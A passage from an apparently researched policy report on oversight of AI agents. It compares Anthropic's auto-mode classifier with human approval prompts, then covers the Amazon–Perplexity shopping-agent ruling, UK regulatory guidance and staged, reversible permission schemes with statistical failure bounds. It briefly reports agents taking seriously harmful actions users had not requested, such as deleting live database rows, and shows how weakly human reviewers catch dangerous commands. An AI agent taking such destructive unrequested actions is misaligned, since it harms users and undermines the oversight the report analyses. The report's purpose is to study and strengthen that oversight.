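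| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Uber's safety driver in Tempe similarly stopped watching a road she had driven many times.

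A better filter does not guarantee less harm, because people may use the agent differently once the prompts are gone. They may give it longer tasks, run several agents at once or stop looking at the screen. The number of dangerous commands that get through is the number attempted multiplied by the share that the check misses. The testers missed 910 out of 1,053 and the classifier missed 116. The two arrangements let through the same number when

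attempts under auto mode ÷ attempts under manual prompts = 910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8

So the gain disappears if auto mode leads to about eight times as many dangerous attempts. This looks unlikely for a typical user if attempts grow in proportion to the amount of work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, which would raise the classifier's 116 misses to 145. But a programmer who used to watch one agent and now runs eight in parallel would cause about as much total harm as before, though with far more work done.

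The break-even also depends on how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and the vendor was paying them to get through a session. A programmer with a live customer database might read more closely. If so, the margin shrinks:

| Share of dangerous commands that users would catch | Missed out of 1,053 | Break-even increase in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (the testers) | 910 | 7.8 times |
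| 50% | 527 | 4.5 times |
| 75% | 263 | 2.3 times |
| 89% (same as the classifier) | 116 | None |

Nobody has published data showing which row applies to real users. The calculation also assumes that every missed command is equally harmful and that the classifier would catch subtle dangers as reliably as obvious ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, which answers the main objection to the experiment. But they had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged about three times as often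 as manual approval sessions, their overall rate of serious harm would be at least as high. The comparison therefore does not show whether attempts have risen towards the break-even.

On balance, the evidence justifies replacing the prompts for ordinary coding, mainly because they had so little effect. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes work, such as changes to live systems.

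Less evidence supports the October extension of auto mode. Anthropic stated that the data in its article were specifically for Claude Code, but the new default covers most Claude apps, where an agent may be handling a user's correspondence or calendar. Unlike code, a sent email can't be checked with a test suite. California requires a robotaxi company to apply again, with new test miles, before it moves to a new type of road, but no authority required anything similar of Anthropic when auto mode moved to new types of work.

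### Amazon sues over a shopping agent

A user can permit an agent to act in the user's account, but another company usually runs the computers that hold the account. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for a user. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Amazon complained that Perplexity did not disclose when the agent was shopping for a person and that it sent sensitive data to its own servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

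In March 2026 a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, to keep Perplexity's Assistant out of Amazon accounts. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. The customers had agreed, but the court thought Amazon's permission mattered too.

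On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The decision turned on the word "access". Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the court's reasoning:

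1. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one doing the accessing.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, or a particular part of it. The Supreme Court had read the word this way in an earlier case.
3. Comet runs on the user's own machine. It requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.
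4. Perplexity's servers therefore never enter Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not, by itself, entry.
5. The person who enters Amazon's computers is the user, with the Assistant's help.

The California claim failed for a similar reason. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had also compared it to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between the two comparisons.

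The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had filed a brief explaining how the browser works, welcomed the ruling. The EFF considered it legally and technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, and remarks in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit seemed to agree.

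Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its August ruling, but the court refused on September 10, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What a preliminary ruling settles

The Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims against Perplexity and so should not have received a temporary order. It sent the case back to the district court, where the lawsuit is still undecided and Amazon can introduce new evidence.

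As a formal precedent, the ruling is still much stronger than the one in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, which came from a single trial judge. Federal district courts in nine western states, including California and Washington, generally have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of a statute, but courts elsewhere may disagree with it.

The ruling's scope is narrower than some headlines implied. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented, which included where the software ran. An agent that opened Amazon's pages from its maker's own servers would be harder to describe as the user's browser. The court also noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). That was true when a customer asked for a particular item, but it is less obviously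 true of an agent with a standing instruction to keep the house supplied, which might visit a dozen shops while its owner sleeps. A later court could distinguish the case on either ground, and the second would become more persuasive as agents gain autonomy.

Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service and sue for breach of contract, and the ruling does not require it to make its site work with Comet. The court's holding that the user accesses the site protects the agent's vendor from a hacking claim. The court did not decide who pays if an agent buys the wrong thing, or whether the same reasoning would make the user liable.

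Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", a view Thierer would support. Collingridge might have answered that limits are easiest to set in a technology's early years. Still, a vague anti-hacking law from the 1980s would have been a poor way to set them, because it would have let each website decide which agents its customers could use, even when the website, like Amazon, had shopping products of its own to protect.

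The *AI AGENT Act*, a bill drafted by Senator Mark Warner's office in June 2026, would help start-ups' agents compete with those of the largest companies. Under the draft, an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would be expected to behave "in fiduciary-like manner", meaning in the user's interest.

### What regulators have told the makers of agents

British regulators have made the most detailed public statements on personal agents. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator, and Ofcom, which regulates communications.

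The DRCF's four regulators began by asking for views at the end of 2025. On March 9, 2026 the CMA published guidance on using agents without breaking consumer law, according to TLT's *Agentic AI*. The DRCF's own paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, explored how agents differ from chatbots and what this meant for the four regulators. Lewis Silkin's summary of its themes, *The DRCF’s quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), says companies should set clear thresholds at which an agent defers to a person, especially where the outcome could change somebody's legal position, and that the person's involvement should be more than a rubber stamp. Anthropic's experiment suggests how hard it is to get people to review an agent's actions properly, since 910 of its 1,053 testers approved a command that could have done serious damage.

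On October 30 the four regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents. On November 16 they wrote to ministers about their joint work and what they expected of firms bringing agents to market (DRCF, 2026). In the letter, they complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the British government's digital service, connected the letter to products such as Meta's Muse.

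About a week later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is most concerned about agents that start payments, arrange loans or make investments by themselves. A company offering such an agent may need the FCA's authorization, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Regulated firms remain responsible for any AI they use, including systems they buy from others, and should know how much autonomy it has. Banks should also work out how to recognize a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

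The last of these questions is unresolved. Addleshaw Goddard reports that a review for the FCA, led by Sheldon Mills, concluded that customers should be able to give an agent limited, revocable and verifiable authority. For example, a customer might let an agent spend £50 a week on groceries, and the shop and the bank could both check the limit. But Britain has no agreed way to identify an agent, and companies are starting to set their own separate standards. In October the FCA said it would develop a framework covering identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

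Other authorities have focused on when an agent needs a person's approval. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework that asks organizations to limit what an agent can access and to choose checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. In October the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called for triggers that would make an agent stop and wait for a person. Both approaches allow agents to act on their own between these stops, which is closer to how users already treat plans and commands than requiring approval for every step would be.

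### Did the regulators lead or follow?

Judging by the dates, UK regulators mostly acted after agents were already in use. When the CMA published its guidance on agents, Claude Code had been available for a year and Amazon had already sued Perplexity. British banks were trying out agents in December 2025, almost a year before the FCA set out its expectations, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The forum said in April 2026 that existing oversight was not keeping up with the challenges agents posed, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

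Finance is a partial exception, because some of the relevant permissions long predate agents. A company that moves customers' money in Britain generally needs authorization first, so the FCA does not have to rush to respond to each new product. It had also encouraged the banks' trials. The Star attributes the banks' lead over European rivals partly to the FCA's schemes for testing AI, in which a firm can try a product under the regulator's supervision. This is closer to California's permit system than to the situation in Italy, where ChatGPT was already available when the regulator acted.

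The weak point is that a company decides for itself whether its product needs authorization, at least until the FCA disagrees. An update can also change whether it is needed. An assistant that compares savings accounts may only be giving information, but letting it move the money could bring it under the payment rules. The FCA says it will keep assessing such products as they change and use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without authorization. It has not yet had to show how it would do this with an agent that millions of people use.

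Legislatures were arguably wise to follow practice. A law passed in 2024 in response to the first agents, requiring human approval of every action, would have mandated a safeguard that failed 86% of the time in Anthropic's test. Companies would have complied, users would have clicked "approve", and the rule would have been hard to repeal because it sounds so reasonable.

That argument counts against only one kind of rule. A regulator could still have required vendors to measure how well their safeguards work and to publish the results for each type of task before widening default permissions. Anthropic voluntarily published a good deal of this information for Claude Code and much less for its other apps. The British statements mainly explain existing duties, so they do not clearly create such a requirement. Cortez's warning about tentative guidance that lingers also applies to them.

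Public services are further behind than finance. Loosemore wrote in November that, as far as he knew, no senior figure in the British government had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent that can fill in a shopping form can also fill in a benefits claim, where a mistake may take longer to correct than a mistaken purchase. He argued that if the government waits, the technology companies will set the terms.

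## Widening agent permissions in stages that can be reversed

Anthropic decided for itself what evidence was enough when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Several researchers have proposed a more gradual approach, in which an agent must earn permissions one at a time, with evidence for each, and can lose them again. Most of these designs date from 2025 and 2026, and companies have tried few of them.

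### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels of autonomy with a user who asks an agent for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model and its tools are the same at every level.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes documents on request | Plans and carries out the research |
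| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan, divides the work, can take over any part |
| Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks for advice | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision the user has reserved | Answers those requests |
| Observer | Works around obstacles and delivers the report | Reads the log, can switch the agent off |

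The last two levels may differ less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user approves whatever the agent asks for, the risk is similar to that of an agent that doesn't ask.

A company may trust an employee's ability to negotiate a contract and still require a manager to sign it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 for a simple pattern-recognition model to C5 for a system that could run a whole operation. This rating limits the system's permissions, which have a separate scale from A1 to A5. If the risk is too high at one permission level, the reviewers consider the next level down. If it is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the company has to redesign the system.

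ExxonMobil has used the method on two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do this without step-by-step supervision (C4), but an unchecked repair can corrupt data that other systems use, so a person supervises it and approves consequential steps (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise recommends stricter control of tasks that are hard to reverse or whose results are hard to check.

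*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes attaching permissions to single skills instead of to the whole agent. In shadow mode, the agent drafts actions but does not carry them out. At the next level, a person approves each draft. At the level after that, the agent acts and a person checks a sample. At the last level, the agent acts freely and people audit it afterwards. A sales agent could freely decide which inquiries to pursue while its contract negotiation was still in shadow mode. Ordinary code outside the language model would check the skill's level before each action. That code could lower the level after a serious failure, but only a person could raise it.

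In other designs, an agent loses authority when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. Feng and colleagues propose certificates, issued by an outside body, that would become invalid if the developer changed the agent's model or tools or used it in a new setting. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) adds an expiry date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) would reduce an agent's authority even if only the conditions around it had changed. During a crash, for example, a trading agent tested in calm markets could lose its permission to trade alone and regain it later.

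| Design | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|
| Separate ratings for capability and permission (Zheng and colleagues) | Two working systems, with measured results left to future work |
| Certificate with an expiry date (Tuan and Sanyal) | An experiment on generating test cases, but not on the certificate |
| Authority that lapses with its evidence (Shajari) | Software tests with a simulated broker |
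| Certificates for levels of autonomy (Feng and colleagues) | On paper only |
| Permissions for single skills (Larsen and Moghaddam) | On paper only |

The ExxonMobil systems are evidence that a company can limit an agent to less than it is capable of doing, but not of how much harm this prevents. There are also many looser proposals. For example, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of growing autonomy and illustrates them with an email agent that it does not present as a real deployment.

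The designs are least developed on how much evidence an agent needs before its permissions are widened. Larsen and Moghaddam leave this open. Tuan and Sanyal would approve an agent that passes 95% of its test scenarios and have a person review one that scores between 80% and 95%. An agent could fail one scenario in twenty and still be approved, which might be tolerable for sorting mail but not for checking customers against a sanctions list.

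### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing on each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

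| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Even if Utah's first 250 reviewed prescription renewals contained no mistakes, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%, or 12 mistakes in every 1,000 renewals. A single mistake raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases reviewed, so the agent would then need about 395 cases to support the same 1.2% bound.

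The same reasoning explains a well-known result about self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how far the cars would have to drive without killing anyone to demonstrate that they were at least as safe as human drivers. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a death and C is the level of confidence, the distance in miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

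Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For 95% confidence, the formula gives about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

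In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained to a mailing list of safety engineers that aerospace engineers had worked on the problem almost 25 years earlier.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not prove self-driving cars safe before release. Waymo has since driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, but largely by selling rides, and with many versions of its software. Evidence about very rare harms may only become available through use, which is the main reason to widen use in stages. More common harms are easier to test for. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match that rate.

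Agents can accumulate cases much faster than cars accumulate miles. An agent that sorts invoices may handle 10,000 in a day, so a large sample is often easy to get. It is harder to make sure that the cases are relevant and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

### A staged scheme for one permission

An imaginary online shop has an agent that drafts refunds for an employee to approve. The agent has drafted 250 without a mistake, and the shop wants it to issue some refunds by itself.

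The shop begins by writing down what the agent may do: refund up to £50, to the card the customer paid with, for an order the warehouse has marked as returned. Permission to "handle complaints" would be too broad, because a good record on refunds is weak evidence of how the agent deals with threats of legal action. The shop also specifies in the permission the model version and the tools it can use. If the shop combines several agents, it should assess them together. In ExxonMobil's sensor-data system, each component rated C3, but the combined system rated C4.

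Next, the shop limits the number of refunds. After 250 clean drafts, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%, so if the shop caps this stage at 1,000 refunds, it should be prepared for about 12 wrong ones, costing at most £600. If these 1,000 are also clean, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.3%, and the next stage can allow 4,000 refunds for the same expected loss. A daily limit is useful too, because software can repeat a mistake very quickly, as Knight Capital's router did.

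The shop must decide before the stage begins what counts as a failure, how many cases it will check and how many failures it will accept. Otherwise it can keep testing until the agent passes. An agent that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 2% chance of completing 250 cases without a failure. If the shop may restart the count after every failure, the agent has about an even chance of passing within thirty attempts.

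Someone other than the shop then checks the record. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company could do this, using both the developer's evidence and its own tests of a working copy. The checker should choose which cases to examine and have access to the original logs. Only checked cases count toward n, so examining 1,000 of 10,000 refunds gives a bound of 0.3%, not 0.03%.

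If reviewers notice only a share s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so the quality of the checking matters as much as the number of cases. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If the shop's reviewers caught bad refunds at the same rate, 250 apparently clean cases would support a bound of nearly 9%.

The permission also needs an expiry date. On that date, the agent goes back to drafting refunds unless the checker has approved a renewal, so a delay in approval cannot extend the permission. Changing the agent's model or tools ends the permission early.

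Finally, the shop needs to be able to withdraw this permission without withdrawing the agent's others, much as California took Waymo off the freeways but not the city streets. It should set the trigger in advance, for instance two wrong refunds in a week, and have simple code withdraw the permission as soon as the trigger is met. A false alarm would take up some employees' time. The code must also stop refunds already in the queue. In Shajari's design, each approval carries a version number. If the agent's authority changes while an action is queued, the number is out of date and the system rejects the action.

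### Easy cases can inflate the record

Suppose that 1% of refunds are awkward, perhaps because the customer paid partly with a gift card, and that the agent gets 2% of these wrong and all the others right. Among 10,000 refunds, about 100 will be awkward, and the agent has a 13% chance of handling them all correctly. Its overall failure rate is 0.02%, which is within the bound. If gift cards then become popular and half the refunds are awkward, the same agent's failure rate rises to 1%, fifty times higher.

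Real failures cluster in this way. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for money laundering. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A badly configured rule had caused both misses by dropping the accent marks from Vietnamese names. Screening more customers whose names had no accent marks would have improved the agent's record without revealing the fault.

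The best reply is to count each kind of case separately, as Utah does with groups of medicines, and calculate the bound for each. The 100 gift-card refunds support a bound of only 3%, so the shop would keep sending those to an employee until it had more cases. It can also add difficult test cases with known answers instead of waiting for such cases to occur.

This helps only with difficulties that someone has thought of. In Tuan and Sanyal's experiment, even the best method of generating test cases covered only 48% of a list of 125 regulatory requirements. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which they may not be. Ten thousand refunds for the same faulty kettle are closer to one independent case than to 10,000. Customers may also discover and share a phrase that makes the agent pay out, and its earlier record would then be no guide to its later performance. The cap on volume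 has to limit the damage from problems that the categories miss.

### Success at one stage may not predict the next

Widening an agent's permissions usually changes its task as well as its supervision. Zheng and colleagues explain that when a person supervises each workflow, the typical failure is an unwanted action. When people only set goals and limits beforehand, more failures come from mistakes in those goals and limits. A clean record under supervision is therefore mostly evidence about unwanted actions, which will matter less once the agent's permissions are widened.

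Ability at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, but when METR asked models to design tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Results inside companies can also fall well short of benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time in real work with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. The estimates were 33 times as long as the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

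The shop can collect evidence about the next stage before it begins. While the agent issues refunds of up to £50, it can also draft refunds of up to £200 in shadow mode, and an employee can compare those drafts with the right decision. The "assisted evaluation" proposed by Feng and colleagues would help separate the agent's performance from its supervisor's. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores too low, a user gives approvals in the next round and advice in the one after, until the agent passes. An agent that passes only with advice is not ready to work without it, even if its record looks good.

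Shadow mode cannot show how people will react to receiving money, because none is paid out. Each promotion is therefore still an experiment, and should begin with a new count and a low cap even when the earlier record justifies trying it.

### A new model may void the evidence

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model is likely to complete at a given success rate, usually 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) that the horizons of leading models double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they roughly triple during a six-month stage and grow tenfold in a year. If a company spent a year earning a permission for its agent, the agent would by then be able to handle tasks only about a tenth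 as long as the newest models could.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while one possible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The shop also can't use a horizon at 50% success to predict whether an agent will get 0.03% of its refunds wrong. The trend is useful here mainly for estimating how soon a company will want to replace its model.

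That can happen sooner than one doubling. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the improvement was very uncertain.

A stage of three or four months is therefore a reasonable maximum for most office work. A company needs to check about 91 cases a day to collect 10,000 in 3.6 months, which is realistic for refunds but not for mergers. Where cases are rare, the company must accept a weaker bound and keep a person involved for longer.

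When a new model arrives, the company can keep the old version in use until the stage ends and meanwhile run the new one on stored cases, instead of starting again. Suppose the old version handled 10,000 cases without failure, and the new version makes the same decisions as the old one on another 10,000. The new version can fail only where the old one would have failed or where the two disagree. Each of these rates has an upper bound of 0.03%, so the new version's failure rate is at most about 0.06%. Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong. A short stage with a low cap can then confirm the result in real use. Feng and colleagues would similarly allow a faster renewal after a minor update.

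This works well for single decisions such as refunds. On a long task, a different choice at the third step changes everything that follows, so stored cases soon stop being a fair comparison. Keeping the old version also depends on the vendor, which may withdraw it, so a company that bases a permission on one version should have a contract that keeps that version available until the permission expires. Agents that rewrite their own instructions or memory while working pose a harder problem. Shajari proposes that such an agent should not automatically keep its authority after a significant change.

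### Slow stages can favor established firms

Requiring every business to collect the same number of cases before widening an agent's permissions favors businesses that are already large. A retailer with 5,000 refunds a day can collect 10,000 cases in two days. A small shop with 20 a day needs 500 days, and by then the leading models' time horizons will have doubled more than four times.

Long stages also delay benefits. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that autonomous cars would learn faster and become safer sooner if more people used them.

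One reply is to require evidence in proportion to the number of actions a firm wants its agent to take. Suppose the authorities will tolerate at most L failures a month from each firm, and a firm wants its agent to act V times a month. The number of clean cases it needs is

n = 3V / L

If L is 3, the number of clean cases needed, n, equals the monthly number of refunds, V. A shop that wants to make 600 refunds a month needs 600 clean cases, and a retailer that wants to make 150,000 needs 150,000. If they already handle that many refunds with an employee approving each one, both can collect the cases they need in a month.

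But this limits the harm each firm can cause without limiting the risk to each customer. The small shop's customers could face a failure rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.002% at the large retailer. The higher rate is acceptable for a refund that someone can correct the next day, but not for a dose of medicine. Where a failure could cause serious injury, every firm should meet the same minimum standard, even though this will leave large firms with some of their advantage. Regulators can reduce that advantage by publishing test cases and successful safety arguments, as they could for robotaxis.

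### Dependence during a stage

All of this assumes the shop can take the permission back, but dependence on the agent grows during the stage, even if the permission stays the same.

Some of the dependence on the agent is technical. Once refunds arrive within seconds, the accounts department may connect its software to the agent, and the website may promise customers instant refunds. Both are convenient, but somebody will have to undo or replace them if the agent stops issuing refunds.

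Staff cuts are harder to reverse than permissions. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue its 1,000 refunds a day. An employee can process 60, so the shop would need 17 people to do the work by hand. If it keeps only five, they can process 300 refunds a day after a rollback, and the backlog grows by 700 a day. The shop can still formally withdraw the permission, but its managers will be very reluctant to do so, and they may begin to explain away the agent's mistakes.

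Once an agent decides refunds, the employees who used to decide them may forget the exceptions, and new employees may never learn them. Customers get used to instant refunds and come to see a two-day wait as a fault. OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it replaced GPT-4o and users demanded it back.

The shop should measure these changes before it asks for a promotion, preferably starting before the first stage so that it has something to compare them with:

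- For connections, it can list every system that acts on the agent's output without a person in between, and record how long each takes to switch to a manual process.
- For staffing, it can divide the number of refunds its employees could process in a day by the number it receives. In the example, this ratio falls from about 1 to 0.3.
- For skill, it can give employees a sample of old cases to decide without the agent, and compare their speed and accuracy with earlier results.
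- For customers' habits, it can return a small random group to the slower process for a week and count the complaints and abandoned purchases.

A rollback drill tests all of these together. Larsen and Moghaddam want a department to pass one before a second department copies its agent, and they expect the first department to be able to return to its old tools the same day. The shop could switch off the agent's refund permission for a day, without warning most of the staff, and measure how long it takes to clear the backlog. A drill like this lets a company record Collingridge's control cost in hours and pounds.

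The promotion rules should limit how long recovery may take, as well as how many failures are allowed. If the drill shows that the shop would need three weeks to recover, the agent should not receive a wider permission, even if it has made no mistakes. The shop can hire or retrain people and try again. If the agent receives the permission anyway, the expiry date will offer little protection, because the checker will have to choose between renewing a doubtful permission and leaving thousands of customers without their money.

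Companies will reasonably object that spare staff use up the savings that made the agent attractive. They can reduce this reserve as evidence accumulates, and it need not cover all the work if employees can deal with urgent cases first and the others can wait. A company might also pay a contractor to provide emergency staff.

A contractor's promise to supply staff during a rollback is least reliable when many of its clients use the same model. If a fault in that model forces them all to roll back at once, the contractor will not have enough people, even though each client passed its own drill. Firms that went back to manual trading during the 2010 flash crash had a similar problem. To find out whether an industry could do without its agents, regulators would have to test several companies at the same time.
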